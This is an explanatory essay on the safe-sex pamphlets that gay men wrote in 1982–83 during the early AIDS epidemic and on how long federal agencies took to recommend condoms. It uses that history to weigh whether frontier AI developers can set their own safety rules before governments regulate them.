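# Safe-sex guidance written by gay men in the early AIDS epidemic, and what it suggests about AI developers governing themselves

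## What was known about AIDS in early 1983, and why compare it with AI?

Acquired immune deficiency syndrome (AIDS) is the late stage of infection with HIV, a virus that destroys white blood cells the immune system depends on. American doctors first reported it in June 1981, in five young gay men in Los Angeles. Researchers needed about two more years to find the virus. Before they found it, gay men in San Francisco and New York, some of them ill with AIDS, wrote practical advice on how to have sex without catching the disease or passing it on. The best-known example is *How to Have Sex in an Epidemic*, a booklet that two New Yorkers with AIDS published in May 1983. Gay men later came to expect condom use during anal sex, though no law required it.

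A few companies build AI systems whose dangers nobody fully understands, and there is still little law governing such systems. Could the companies, their staff or other people close to the technology set safety rules for themselves in the meantime? The gay men who wrote safe-sex guidance in 1982 and 1983 did something similar, and enough time has passed to see how it went.

### The epidemic in the spring of 1983

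The Centers for Disease Control (CDC), the US federal agency that tracks disease outbreaks, reported in *Prevention of Acquired Immune Deficiency Syndrome (AIDS)*, dated 4 March 1983, that there had been over 1,200 reported cases since June 1981 and over 450 deaths. Those numbers were small for a country of more than 200 million people, but the trend was frightening. Doctors had reported about one case a day in 1981 and were reporting three or four a day by the winter of 1982–83. Over 60% of patients diagnosed more than a year earlier had died.

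AIDS cases and deaths kept rising through the spring. *A Timeline of HIV and AIDS*, on the federal website HIV.gov, lists 1,450 cases and 558 deaths by 25 May, the day the *New York Times* ran its first front-page story on AIDS. The CDC's *Acquired Immunodeficiency Syndrome (AIDS) Update* (1983) reports 1,641 cases and 644 deaths by 20 June. That is a death rate of 39%, which understates how deadly the disease was because so many patients had only recently fallen ill. When the total reached 3,000 cases, the CDC noted that half of those patients had been diagnosed since February 1983.

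Gay and bisexual men made up 71% of the June cases. People who injected drugs made up 17%, people born in Haiti 5% and people with haemophilia 1%. New York City had 45% of all cases and San Francisco had 10%. A gay man in either city might well know someone who was dying, while for most Americans AIDS was a distant problem that got little news coverage.

Nobody had yet established the cause, but investigators had good evidence about how the disease spread. Curran and Jaffe (2011), in *AIDS*, later described how that evidence built up; James Curran had led the CDC's task force on the new disease, and Harold Jaffe had run one of its main studies. In early 1982 a member of the gay community in Los Angeles told a CDC officer there that some cases might be linked through sex. The officer and a colleague looked into 13 of the first 19 cases in the area and found that nine of those men had had sex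 with another AIDS patient in the five years before they fell ill. They then widened the inquiry to 90 patients across the country and found sexual links among 40 of them, in ten cities. A separate study compared 50 gay men who had the disease with healthy gay men of the same age, race and city. The patients had been much more sexually active and had more often had other sexually transmitted infections.

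Blood appeared to be a second route of transmission, because there were cases among transfusion recipients and among people with haemophilia, who depended on products made from the pooled plasma of more than a thousand donors. The pattern resembled that of hepatitis B, a virus that spreads through sex and blood. By March 1983 the CDC believed that a transmissible agent caused AIDS. Curran and Jaffe recalled that many scientists still doubted it, "whether because of competing hypotheses or merely denial".

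Some doctors and patients in New York thought that no single new germ caused AIDS, and that repeated infections with common ones wore the immune system down until it failed. The 1983 booklet endorsed this multifactorial theory, which was wrong.

The largest gap in knowledge was the number of people already infected. The CDC estimated in March 1983 that the disease stayed hidden for between several months and two years. *Reflections on 30 Years of AIDS* (De Cock, Jaffe and Curran, 2011) puts the true figure at about eleven years in adults. Researchers in San Francisco had recruited some 7,000 gay men from 1978 onwards for work on hepatitis B. When they later tested the stored blood, they found that 30% of the men already had HIV in 1981, when the first few of them developed AIDS. Curran and Jaffe applied that rate nationally and estimated that 200,000 to 300,000 gay men were infected by 1981.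 The estimate is rough, since San Francisco was one of the worst-hit cities and men who joined a hepatitis study were hardly typical. Even if it is several times too high, the 1,200 cases the CDC had recorded by March 1983 were a tiny fraction of the infections.

In early 1983, a man could not find out whether he or a partner was infected, because the first commercial blood test arrived only in March 1985. The CDC warned that careful histories and physical examinations would miss some people who could transmit the disease. Doctors could treat some of the infections and cancers that AIDS caused, but they had no drug against the underlying condition until AZT in 1987. French researchers reported the virus on 20 May 1983, and most scientists accepted it as the cause only after another year of work. Until then, according to the congressional Office of Technology Assessment's *Review of the Public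 Health Service's Response to AIDS* (1985), prevention had to rest on observing who fell ill and how.

### The people and the agencies

The main government body was the Public Health Service, the federal organisation that included the CDC, the Food and Drug Administration and the National Institutes of Health. All three agencies supported the recommendations of March 1983. Congress did not pass a bill with funds specifically for AIDS until 18 May 1983, almost two years after the first report. The bill provided $12 million.

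Gay men had started organising long before that. In August 1981 the writer Larry Kramer gathered more than 80 men in his New York apartment and raised $6,635 for research. According to HIV.gov, this was essentially all the new money, public or private, raised to fight the epidemic for the rest of that year. Kramer was a key founder of Gay Men's Health Crisis, a service group that opened in January 1982. That May a volunteer set up its advice line on his home telephone and took 100 calls on the first night. In San Francisco, the dermatologist Marcus Conant and the activist Cleve Jones founded the organisation that became the San Francisco AIDS Foundation.

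Three men with AIDS recur in the story of the safe-sex guidance. Wright (2013), a physician's history of the first activists with the disease, follows all three. Bobbi Campbell was a nurse in San Francisco. Conant diagnosed him in October 1981 with Kaposi's sarcoma, a cancer that often accompanied AIDS. Within two months, Campbell was writing about it in a local gay newspaper and had put photographs of his lesions in a pharmacy window so that other men would recognise theirs. In New York, Michael Callen, a musician, and Richard Berkowitz, a writer and sex worker, were both patients of Joseph Sonnabend, an infectious-disease doctor with a background in immunology research, who had developed the multifactorial theory.

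These men disagreed. Callen and Berkowitz publicly "declared war" on promiscuity, which earned them a reputation among other gay men as moral crusaders. Campbell saw nothing wrong with having many partners if the sex was safe. Kramer wanted to scare people into action, and in March 1983 he published a furious essay titled "1,112 and Counting", after the number of cases so far. Campbell replied in a letter to a newspaper that panic was as deadly to gay men as the disease.

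He had reason to worry about panic. Chuck Morris, a former newspaper publisher with AIDS, lost his home twice while he was in hospital. The second time, a roommate phoned and threatened to kill him if he came back. In May 1983 a leading medical journal published a report that wrongly suggested household contact might spread AIDS, and alarmed press coverage followed. Psychiatrists had classed homosexuality as an illness until a few years earlier, so many gay men were quick to suspect anyone, including Callen and Berkowitz, who told them to change their sex lives.

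### Norms, official advice and binding rules

Retellings of the AIDS story tend to blur together three ways of getting people to behave safely. Seat belts show the difference.

A *norm* is a rule of conduct that people follow because they expect others to follow it and think they should. For example, a driver is following a norm when she wears a seat belt because her passengers would think it odd if she didn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* similarly describes norms as a group's rules about what is allowed, required or forbidden, typically enforced by social sanctions.

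*Official advice* is a recommendation from a public authority that carries no penalty for those who ignore it. The Public Health Service issued such advice in March 1983. It recommended avoiding sexual contact with people known or suspected to have AIDS, and it asked members of high-risk groups not to give blood. *The Privilege of Persuasion*, a law review article on the CDC's public messaging, describes such recommendations as legally "little more than expert suggestions", though state and local governments often rely on them when writing their own rules.

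A *binding rule* is a law or regulation backed by penalties. Federal health agencies can also make binding rules. The Congressional Research Service's *Scope of CDC Authority Under Section 361* describes a power to issue regulations to prevent the spread of communicable disease. The CDC used this power in 2020 to halt some evictions during the COVID-19 pandemic.

American drivers in the early 1980s had plenty of advice to wear seat belts, but wearing them was not much of a norm. CDC's *Seat Belt Use* summarises surveys from 1981 to 1983 in which 76% of adults said they wore a belt only sometimes, seldom or never. Ignorance does not explain this, since the Marist Poll cites a carmaker-funded study, reported in 1985, in which 86% of Americans believed that belts saved lives and 41% used them.

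Then New York became the first state to make wearing seat belts compulsory, from December 1984. Roadside observers found 16% of people wearing belts before the law, 57% three months after it took effect, and 46% after six months. The law quickly raised belt use, which years of advice had failed to do, but part of the gain was lost while the law was still in force.

New Hampshire is now the only state with no seat belt law, yet the National Safety Council reports that 78.2% of front-seat occupants there wear one. Without a legal penalty, probably much of that use comes from a norm, although warning chimes and habits picked up in other states must also help. California, which has a law and enforces it strictly, reaches 97.5%. The difference matters because even when most people follow a norm, most of the deaths can be among those who don't. In New Hampshire, 59% of the vehicle occupants killed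 on the road were not wearing a belt.

*Self-governance*, the wider term, means that a group or an industry sets its own rules and upholds them with little or no involvement from the state. It usually relies on norms, since a group without legal powers has few other tools. The gay men who wrote safe-sex advice were governing themselves in this sense. When the government later took up similar recommendations, it issued them as advice rather than law.

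### The comparison with AI

*Frontier developers*, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. These models write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks with little supervision, and the same abilities could help someone attack a computer network or make a weapon. People ask whether these companies can govern themselves mainly because they are the first to know what their models can do. A developer can test a new model for months before any outsider uses it, and it employs many of the people who understand how such models work. Legislatures move more slowly and have less of that knowledge. Several developers have published safety frameworks, which are policies that set out which dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if they find one. The obvious worry is that these companies earn money by moving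 fast, and that their mistakes could harm people who never agreed to the risk.

With both AIDS in 1983 and AI now, the people closest to a new danger saw it first, before the state had decided what to do. The AIDS case suggests that such people can write workable safety rules before the state does, and that others will follow those rules.

Put that way, the claim can be tested, and it requires three separate things. Someone has to write rules before the authorities do, and those rules have to reduce the danger. The rules then have to spread beyond the group that wrote them. And the people they reach have to follow them, even when it is inconvenient and nobody is checking.

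A group can succeed at one of these and still fail at the others. It can misread the danger and write rules that protect nobody, a risk for men working from a mistaken theory of the disease. Good advice may not reach people outside the city where its writers live. In 1983 more than half of the reported cases were in New York and San Francisco, but the virus was going to spread further. People may also ignore a sound rule that nearly everyone knows, as most drivers did with seat belts.

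Each achievement also needs its own kind of evidence. One can judge the writing by comparing the early pamphlets with what scientists later learned about HIV, and their dates with those of the official recommendations. Print runs and later adoption by health agencies are evidence of how far the advice spread. It is hardest to establish whether men followed it, because that takes surveys of their sexual behavior and measurements of how many became infected, and new infections can fall for reasons unrelated to any advice.

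## Who wrote the first safe-sex guidance, and what did it say?

The men who wrote safe-sex guidance in 1982 and 1983 built on earlier work by gay doctors and nurses, who had spent much of the 1970s treating sexually transmitted infections in gay men and working out how to prevent them. Blair (2017), in *Safe sex in the 1970s*, found that gay health workers and their allies began drafting safer-sex guidelines several years before AIDS, through groups such as the National Coalition of Gay Sexually Transmitted Disease Services and Bay Area Physicians for Human Rights. Blair calls them "amphibious" because they belonged to both the health professions and the community they were advising.

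Gay men also had their own clinics. Katie Batza, a historian quoted in Medical Xpress (2018), describes a national network of gay health services with its own clinicians, outreach, research and relationships with drug companies. Some clinics were almost hidden, in alleys and side streets. They treated men who were afraid to come out to their own doctors, though their founders were mainly concerned with venereal disease. When AIDS arrived, doctors from large medical centres went to these clinics to learn about it.

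Hepatitis B, which a man can carry for years while looking and feeling well, was a particular worry. Many gay men had joined vaccine trials or given plasma to help make a vaccine. So by 1981 gay health workers already had experience of an infection that could go unnoticed and spread through body fluids. Blair credits them with the concept of "bodily fluids", which focuses on what passes between two people rather than who they are. They also came up with a "safe sex hanky", an addition to the code of coloured handkerchiefs that some gay men wore to signal what they were looking for.

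Hardly any gay men used condoms. In *Safe Sex 3.0*, an interview in POZ, a magazine for people with HIV, Berkowitz recalled that one of the pleasures of gay sex was not having to worry about pregnancy. Doctors could cure most of the infections that men caught, so there seemed little reason to use condoms.

### *Play Fair!*, San Francisco, June 1982

The Sisters of Perpetual Indulgence, a group of men who dressed as nuns, wrote the first pamphlet. The group started in 1979, when three friends walked around San Francisco in habits over Easter weekend, and later staged protests and raised money for charity. Two of the Sisters, Bobbi Campbell and Baruch Golden, were public health nurses, and Campbell already had the lesions of Kaposi's sarcoma. The two nurses wanted to write a guide to sexual health that gay men would actually read. They worked on it with several other Sisters and recruited a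 doctor, William Olden, and a cartoonist, Gary Ostrom.

The group paid for printing with donations and gave the pamphlet away. POZ reports that they handed it to some 16,000 people at the city's gay freedom parade on 27 June 1982, when only a few hundred cases of the disease were known.

The Sisters of Perpetual Indulgence's *Play Fair!* opens with a comic story in which Mother Superior notices "sniffling, coughing, grimacing, scratching" around the convent. Many of the nuns think they have stubborn colds, but they have a range of sexually transmitted diseases, and Mother Superior sets out to teach them some responsibility.

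The practical part is more conventional. It recommends condoms, regular tests and washing, warns against anonymous sex and douching, and lists 15 clinics in San Francisco where gay men could expect a decent reception. Entries on individual infections then describe the symptoms, how a man catches the infection, what happens if he ignores it, and the cure. The last entry is on guilt and lists self-respect and love as the treatment.

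The pamphlet was a general guide to sexual health. AIDS did not yet have that name, so the pamphlet listed two of the illnesses it caused, Kaposi's sarcoma and *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, alongside herpes, scabies and hepatitis. Condoms were one recommendation among many, and some of the others could do little against AIDS. Avoiding anonymous sex, for example, protects a man only if knowing his partner's name changes how he behaves.

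Popular accounts often credit the 1983 New York booklet with inventing safe sex. *How To Have Sex in an Epidemic*, an anniversary article in the Australian gay newspaper OUTinPerth, calls it the first safe-sex booklet. A 2008 history of HIV prevention in *The Lancet* credited both the New York booklet and *Play Fair!*, but dated both to 1983. Sonnabend wrote in POZ (2013) that *Play Fair!* appeared in 1982 and was the first to recommend condoms. The library of the University of California, San Francisco holds a copy of the Sisters of Perpetual Indulgence's *Play Fair pamphlet* (1982), and its copyright date supports his dating. A gay Democratic club in San Francisco published a third early guide, *Can We Talk?*, at the start of 1983.

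### Two patients and their doctor

*How to Have Sex in an Epidemic* began in Sonnabend's medical office in Greenwich Village. In August 1982 Sonnabend told Berkowitz, then 26, that he had early symptoms of AIDS. Berkowitz assumed he was going to die. According to Berkowitz, Sonnabend replied that the disease was too new for anyone to be an expert on it, and asked why he should believe the experts who called it hopeless. Berkowitz began working in the office, read through Sonnabend's library, and met Callen, another patient.

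In November the two patients published their attack on promiscuity in the *New York Native*, a gay newspaper. The *Native* rejected a second article, "A Warning to Gay Men with AIDS", as too controversial. Berkowitz recalls that he, Callen and Sonnabend then paid to run it as an advertisement, and that a San Francisco paper reprinted it for free.

Neither article told men how to have sex safely, and Berkowitz had doubts about simply telling them to stop. He had been doing sex work to pay for graduate school but had stopped when he learned about AIDS. One night in December a client turned up anyway. Berkowitz explained the disease to him, expecting him to leave, but the man asked for a session in leather with masturbation and no intercourse. After the client left, Berkowitz typed the title of the future booklet.

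He wrote it as a magazine article. *Mandate*, a gay magazine, accepted it in February 1983 but was going to take nine months to print it. Sonnabend suggested they publish it themselves, and Callen joined them to turn the article into a booklet.

Berkowitz's account makes the text sound mostly his, while Sonnabend remembers the three of them collaborating easily and Callen and Berkowitz being ideal writing partners. The two accounts are compatible. Sonnabend supplied the medical reasoning, Berkowitz the original draft and the working knowledge of what men did, and Callen much of the political argument. Callen's partner, Richard Dworkin, edited the text. Dworkin and Sonnabend noticed that the draft never mentioned love, and the authors added a section about it.

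Randall Klose donated $5,000 to the project, and Callen put in his tax refund. Sonnabend rented a mailbox and opened an account for their imprint, News from the Front. They printed 5,000 copies of the forty-page booklet and left some of them in bars. No health agency or gay organisation backed it. They received letters of thanks from all over the country, but also a good deal of hostility.

### The reasoning in the booklet

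Callen and Berkowitz began by asking how the cause of AIDS, whatever it was, got from one body into another. Berkowitz had been pestering Sonnabend for weeks about ways to make sex safe, until Sonnabend lost his temper and told him what he was seeing in his own practice. Patients who had caught rectal infections were showing signs of AIDS, while patients who had caught infections of the mouth or penis were not. A man usually gets rectal gonorrhoea by being the receptive partner in anal sex without a condom, so men with a history of it had probably done this. Callen and Berkowitz had been ready to rule out anal sex altogether, but now they could separate the risks to the two partners.

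This was one doctor's impression of his own patients, and Berkowitz's account of it dates from decades later. But others were noticing the same thing. *Preventing the heterosexual epidemic*, a history of the Danish response to AIDS, quotes a doctor who came back from a conference in New Orleans in 1983 and reported that infections occurred in men with many partners and in receptive partners in anal intercourse, and that nobody understood why.

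Next, the authors went through the sex acts gay men had with each other and judged whether, and how easily, each could get semen or another fluid that might carry infection into someone's body. The table compares their main rankings with what scientists later learned about HIV.

| Act | Risk of AIDS, according to the booklet | Advice in the booklet | In the light of HIV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receptive anal sex | Highest | Partner wears a condom | Right |
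| Insertive anal sex | Little or none | Wear a condom anyway, to protect the partner | Wrong: the insertive partner can catch HIV too, though less easily |
| Giving oral sex | Moderate | Use a condom or keep semen out of the mouth; spit out any that gets in | Too high |
| Receiving oral sex | Probably none | Wash, and do not ejaculate in the partner's mouth | About right |
| Oral contact with the anus | High | Avoid, except in a monogamous couple who have both had tests | Wrong for HIV, though it spreads other infections |
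| Kissing | Moderate | Keep lips closed to lower the risk | Wrong |
| Contact with urine | To be avoided, above all in the rectum | Avoid | Wrong for HIV |
| Masturbating together | Low | A good alternative | Right |

The most serious mistake in the table concerns insertive anal sex. Sonnabend's observation was much better evidence that receptive sex was dangerous than that insertive sex was safe. AIDS is slow to appear, so a man who looked well in early 1983 could have had HIV for years. If insertive partners caught the virus less often, few of them would have fallen ill yet, and a single doctor could easily have seen none. The authors did at least tell these men to wear condoms, though to protect their partners.

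After ranking the acts, the authors suggested safer alternatives to the dangerous ones. For anal sex, they recommended condoms. They warned that condoms could tear, since most were designed for vaginal sex, and advised men who would never get used to them to at least withdraw before ejaculating. Withdrawal is a poor substitute for a condom in preventing HIV, but the advice was for men who weren't going to use one anyway. The authors also suggested masturbation clubs with posted rules, and sex toys that each man washed and didn't share.

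The Danish doctors drew a different conclusion from similar observations. They recommended that gay men have fewer partners and make sure their partners did the same, and that AIDS patients have no sexual contact at all. Much of the American advice was also to have fewer partners, which made some sense. The New York Review of Books reported that summer that AIDS patients in an early CDC study had averaged 60 male partners a year, compared with 25 for the healthy men in the comparison group.

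Callen and Berkowitz answered with the example of a man who has sex only twelve times a year but changes nothing about what he does. They argued that he is still at high risk. A rough calculation supports this. They estimated that a quarter of sexually active gay men were carrying cytomegalovirus (CMV), the common virus they suspected of helping to cause AIDS. If the man picks twelve different partners at random, the chance that none of them is a carrier is 0.75 to the twelfth power, or about 3%. Stored blood later showed that 30% of the San Francisco men had HIV in 1981, and at that prevalence the chance of avoiding a carrier is about 1%.

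Sex with a carrier does not always transmit the virus, and twelve partners are still safer than sixty. But cutting down without changing anything else left a man exposed, while a condom protected him with every partner. This argument for condoms is stronger if the writers' own theory is false. They thought the damage built up over repeated infections, so having half as much sex should help quite a lot, but if a single virus causes AIDS, one encounter can be enough to infect someone.

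In the final part of the method, the authors wrote that a man should never separate his own health from the health of the men he slept with. They therefore asked insertive partners to wear condoms, even though they thought these men were in little danger themselves. They also told people with AIDS that they had an ethical obligation to tell potential partners about their illness. In the section on love, they made the argument emotionally, writing that if you love someone, even for one night, "you will not want to make them sick".

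Much of the booklet is practical advice. It recommends staying sober enough to make decisions. For bathhouses, where men often had sex without speaking, it suggests opening with something as bland as "been here long?" and then mentioning condoms. If the other man takes offence, the reader should politely move on. It also advises sex workers to advertise protected sex and agree on the rules before meeting a client, advice that presumably drew on Berkowitz's own experience of sex work.

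Their advice on judging a partner's health was less convincing. They advised looking over his body in good light as part of foreplay, which might reveal a sore or a rash, but most men with HIV in 1983 had no visible signs. They also described closed circles of uninfected friends who had sex only with one another, and acknowledged that this relied on everyone being trustworthy. A worse problem was that the members had no way to find out whether they were uninfected to begin with.

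Edward King, who wrote the safer-sex book *Safety in Numbers*, credits Berkowitz and Callen with providing the model for safer-sex campaigns ever since. Berkowitz chose the praise that appears on the booklet's web page, including King's, so it is hardly neutral. King's claim is still plausible if it refers to the method. The Sisters had already recommended condoms, but the New Yorkers explained why a condom mattered more than most other things a man might do, which let readers work out the risk of situations the booklet did not cover.

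### One precaution, two theories

This guidance was based on a mistaken theory of what caused AIDS. Callen, Berkowitz and Sonnabend (1983) told readers near the beginning of *How to Have Sex in an Epidemic* that their guidelines rested on "the particular theory regarding the cause of AIDS to which we subscribe".

According to their multifactorial theory, CMV did much of the damage. Most adults catch this virus at some point, usually without much harm, but it can disturb the immune system. Sonnabend knew that about 90% of gay men at clinics for sexually transmitted diseases in the 1970s had antibodies to CMV, compared with 54% of heterosexual men. Researchers had found live virus in the semen of about 40% of one group of gay men in New York. Studies of transplant patients had shown that a person could catch CMV more than once. The authors therefore supposed that repeatedly taking in infected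 semen, while also catching other diseases, would wear out a man's immune system until it collapsed.

The rival theory was that a single new virus caused AIDS. Its supporters, The New York Review of Books explained, pointed out that the disease had appeared in groups with very different ways of life. A virus in blood and semen could explain why both men with haemophilia and regulars at New York bathhouses fell ill. Those who favoured the multifactorial theory had to suppose that different people had ruined their immune systems in different ways and ended up with the same disease.

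Supporters of the multifactorial theory, however, pointed out that nobody had found a new virus in patients, or in laboratory animals injected with patients' fluids and tissues. The disease had also stayed within a fairly narrow part of the population, which seemed strange for a new infection. Supporters of the single-virus theory replied that finding a virus can take years. They added that the multifactorial theory implied that all AIDS patients had a history of repeated infections, which nobody had shown.

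In the spring of 1983, a man who had read both sides and could not decide between them still had good reason to want his partner to wear a condom when he was the receptive partner in anal sex. If the multifactorial theory was true, the condom would keep out semen that might carry CMV and spare his immune system another infection. If the single-virus theory was true, it would keep out semen that might carry the new virus. Sonnabend gave this justification in POZ thirty years later, saying that condoms could prevent transmission of an unrecognised new virus or repeated infections with a known one.

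The advice held whichever theory was right, because it depended only on what the two had in common. Both implied that something infectious in semen was dangerous and could easily enter the body through the rectum. The evidence about receptive partners fitted both theories, so it could not be used to choose between them, but a man could act on that evidence without knowing which theory was right.

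Other recommendations depended on CMV, and these did not last. The authors told readers to get tested for it, either through a blood test for antibodies or by having a laboratory look for the virus in urine and semen. The tests cost about $200, and ordinary clinics did not routinely offer them. More importantly, they could not detect HIV. The warnings about kissing and urine also did not last. They made sense on the authors' theory because CMV is present in saliva and urine, but people do not catch HIV from either.

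People who believed a single virus caused AIDS were also unsure which fluids carried it, so some of this caution would probably have appeared anyway. The later guide *Practicing safer sex* lists kissing as safe but French kissing as only "possibly safe", and still lists contact with urine as unsafe.

OUTinPerth concludes that, apart from omitting the drugs that now prevent transmission, the booklet's advice would hold up today if one replaced CMV with HIV and removed the references to urine and saliva. That is nearly right, but one would also have to correct the booklet's claims about insertive partners and about the danger of sex with someone who had AIDS.

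### Did the wrong theory mislead readers?

Gay Men's Health Crisis, which favoured the single-virus theory, offered to buy all 5,000 copies if the authors removed the multifactorial theory, but they refused. The group's objection was reasonable, because a reader who trusted the authors on condoms might trust them on everything else.

How much harm a mistake could do depended on whether the advice was too cautious or not cautious enough. A man who gave up open-mouthed kissing lost some pleasure and affection for no benefit, but he did not raise his risk of catching HIV. The authors knew the loss was real and discussed what avoiding kissing would do to gay men's lives.

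Other errors could have made readers less careful than they should have been. A couple might pay for CMV tests, get reassuring results and take risks they would otherwise have avoided. A man might skip the condom when he was the insertive partner, at least with someone he did not much care about. The authors also thought that a person with AIDS who had unprotected sex was probably in more danger than his partner, because his immune system could not cope with another infection. This was wrong, and believing it could put the partner in serious danger. Anyone who believed that AIDS came from many exposures might not worry enough about one lapse.

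The theory also encouraged false hope. Callen and Berkowitz thought that men who were already ill might get better if they avoided further exposure to semen and CMV, but HIV stays in the body whatever the patient does.

No one has counted the readers who were harmed in these ways. The booklet's practical advice must have limited the harm, since it recommended condoms even where the booklet's theory implied little danger. It told insertive partners to wear them, and it approved of sex between a person with AIDS and his lover only if the two were monogamous and used protection. A reader who followed this advice was much safer than one who used the theory to work out his own exceptions.

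Berkowitz replied to the booklet's critics on his website in July 2025. He wrote that for forty years they had attacked it for getting the cause of AIDS wrong and ignored what it got right. When people start dying of something new, scientists have to propose theories and act on them, and those theories are often wrong in detail. HIV turned out to enter the body through receptive anal sex, just as he and his co-authors had said of CMV.

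This is a good defence of the condom advice but a weaker one of the theory, because HIV and CMV happened to share the most important route of transmission. If AIDS had spread mainly through saliva, a booklet built around semen could have done great harm. But its writers also had evidence for the route from the histories of Sonnabend's patients, which did not depend on CMV, so they were not right about receptive sex merely by luck.

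Berkowitz has conceded part of the objection. In a 2013 interview with Mark Adnum, he listed "dismissing that there was a new virus" among their mistakes. He also called the booklet more conservative than it needed to be, because its basic message was to keep semen out of your rectum when you don't know your partner's status. In May 1983, nobody could know his partner's status. Berkowitz was right that the booklet was too cautious about kissing, but it was not cautious enough about insertive sex.

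His dates are also wrong. Berkowitz's website puts the discovery of HIV three years after the booklet, and he told Adnum that their insight about receptive sex came almost two years before the discovery. French researchers reported the virus in *Science* on 20 May 1983, the month the booklet came out. Berkowitz may be thinking of the name HIV, which dates from 1986. The mistake makes the authors look years ahead of the virologists.

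Still, that report did not settle the question immediately. The essay in The New York Review of Books, which gives case numbers up to 1 July, said that nobody had identified the agent. The authors were therefore working with a theory that was still plausible in May 1983. By 1985 the theory was obsolete, but anyone who picked up an old copy would still have found it there.

Sonnabend argued, more surprisingly, that the mistaken theory was what allowed them to recommend condoms at all. In POZ he recalled that people imagined the new virus was so infectious that a single exposure would infect someone, and that infection would always kill. Anyone who believed that would hesitate to trust a man's life to a condom, and abstinence or a single faithful partner would have seemed the only responsible advice. Under the mistaken theory, AIDS took many exposures, so a condom that sometimes failed was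 still well worth using.

That may well be how it felt in Sonnabend's office, but the Sisters of Perpetual Indulgence had recommended condoms without the theory eleven months earlier, in a pamphlet that called the new illnesses "mysterious".

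## Was this guidance ahead of the government, and how did it become standard?

The Public Health Service issued its first recommendations on preventing AIDS on 4 March 1983, eight months after the Sisters of Perpetual Indulgence handed out *Play Fair!* and two months before the New York booklet *How to Have Sex in an Epidemic* came out. If safe sex is dated from the New York booklet, the government had already given some advice by then, but it had not told gay men to use condoms. Federal officials took at least another ten months to mention condoms at all, and three years to recommend them with any conviction.

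### The official advice, 1983 to 1988

Only one of the five recommendations of March 1983 dealt with sex, and the other four were about who should give blood, how to screen it, when to transfuse it and how to make safer blood products for people with haemophilia. On sex, the CDC told people to avoid contact with anyone known or suspected to have AIDS, and warned members of high-risk groups that having multiple partners made them more likely to develop it. This gave readers little guidance, because men who looked well could pass on the disease, and a man with fewer partners still had no advice on what kinds of sex to have with them.

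Even the warning about partners came four months after November 1982, when Callen and Berkowitz called for an end to promiscuity. The CDC also acknowledged that several groups, including the National Gay Task Force and an association of gay doctors, had already issued statements on prevention. According to the CDC, these groups agreed on the need to protect the blood supply.

Condoms seem to have first appeared in federal advice in 1984, in the brochure *What Gay and Bisexual Men Should Know About AIDS*. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that it dealt with condoms and clean needles "very briefly". The next mention came in the CDC's *Provisional Public Health Service Inter-Agency Recommendations for Screening Donated Blood and Plasma*, dated 11 January 1985. These were mainly instructions for blood banks, but they included advice for people who probably had the virus. The CDC told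 them that condoms were not proven to work against it, but that consistent use "may reduce transmission". A gay man who had no reason to think he was infected is unlikely to have looked there for advice.

By 14 March 1986, the CDC's wording had changed from "may" to "should". Its *Additional Recommendations to Reduce Sexual and Drug Abuse-Related Transmission* (1986) recommended that health workers give the condom advice to everyone at increased risk, whether they had tested positive or negative. It also recommended that infected people tell prospective partners, as Callen and Berkowitz had asked people with AIDS to do in 1983.

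Later in 1986 C. Everett Koop, the Surgeon General and the government's leading spokesman on health, wrote a report for the public. In a reprint, the U.S. Public Health Service's *Surgeon General's Report on Acquired Immune Deficiency Syndrome* (1987), Koop tells people at risk to use a condom from start to finish during intercourse, and explicitly includes anal as well as vaginal intercourse.

The health department then mailed an AIDS brochure to every household, a task Congress had ordered it to complete by 30 June 1988. According to the Los Angeles Times' *AIDS Advice for Every U.S. Household*, the project cost about $17 million and called for 110 million copies in English, plus four million in Spanish for community groups to hand out. The brochure recommended condoms for sexually active people who did not limit themselves to one partner, and it had a section headed "What Is All The Talk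 About Condoms?"

The table measures the delay from each of the two peer-written guides.

| Official advice | Intended readers | Advice on condoms | Time after *Play Fair!* | Time after *How to Have Sex in an Epidemic* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brochure, 1984 | Gay and bisexual men | Very brief mention | 18 to 30 months | 8 to 19 months |
| Blood-screening recommendations, January 1985 | People probably infected | May reduce transmission | 2 years 6 months | 1 year 8 months |
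| Additional recommendations, March 1986 | People at increased risk and those counselling them | Should reduce transmission | 3 years 8 months | 2 years 10 months |
| Surgeon General's report, 1986 | The public | Use from start to finish if either partner may be infected | About 4 years | About 3 years |
| Household brochure, May and June 1988 | Every household | Recommended for people with more than one partner | 5 years 11 months | 5 years |

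So on condoms the Sisters were at least a year and a half ahead of the federal government. Their lead over local officials is less certain, because some cities acted sooner. The San Francisco Department of Public Health's *AIDS in Gay Men brochure* dates from May 1983, the same month as the New York booklet and eleven months after *Play Fair!*.

Gay men's advice also differed from the government's more than the dates suggest. In February 1985 the Office of Technology Assessment judged that gay organisations' brochures gave "much more explicit and practical advice" on which practices were safer. One of its examples, a set of guidelines from the National Coalition of Gay Sexually Transmitted Disease Services, had reached a third edition by 1983. Gay men were already revising their guides while federal officials were still deciding whether to recommend condoms.

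### Why federal officials took longer

The Office of Technology Assessment offered several explanations. Some people would see advice on safer gay sex as condoning homosexuality. Scientists did not yet know enough to support definite guidelines. Gay men might also distrust sexual advice from the federal government, suspecting that it was based on prejudice or weak evidence.

Scientific caution explains the hedged wording better than it explains the silence on condoms. In March 1983 nobody had yet identified the cause of AIDS, so neither condoms nor the advice on blood donation had been tested against it. The Public Health Service still asked every member of the high-risk groups to stop giving blood, calling its recommendations "prudent measures" while conceding that many members were at little risk. The same reasoning would have supported condoms, which were cheap and already known to offer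 some protection against other sexually transmitted diseases.

The evidence the CDC eventually cited points the same way. In March 1986 it still described condoms' effectiveness against the virus as under study, and it supported its "should" with laboratory work on chlamydia and herpes from 1983 and 1984. One of the herpes researchers was Marcus Conant, the dermatologist who had diagnosed Bobbi Campbell. The National Library of Medicine's *Condoms as Safer Sex* reports more direct evidence from 1985, when researchers at the University of California, San Francisco confirmed that condoms could prevent the spread of HIV. That may have made the CDC more confident, but a good part of its published case had been available for well over a year. Fear of appearing to approve of gay sex probably accounts for much of the rest of the delay, particularly given what happened later to federal education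 grants.

Officials waited for better science and still repeated the mistakes in the New York booklet. In January 1985 the CDC listed intimate kissing as a possible risk, and in March 1986, almost three years after scientists identified the virus, it advised people to avoid a possibly infected partner's saliva and urine. The amateurs' 1983 advice about kissing was no more wrong than this, though the CDC's caution was understandable because scientists had found the virus in saliva.

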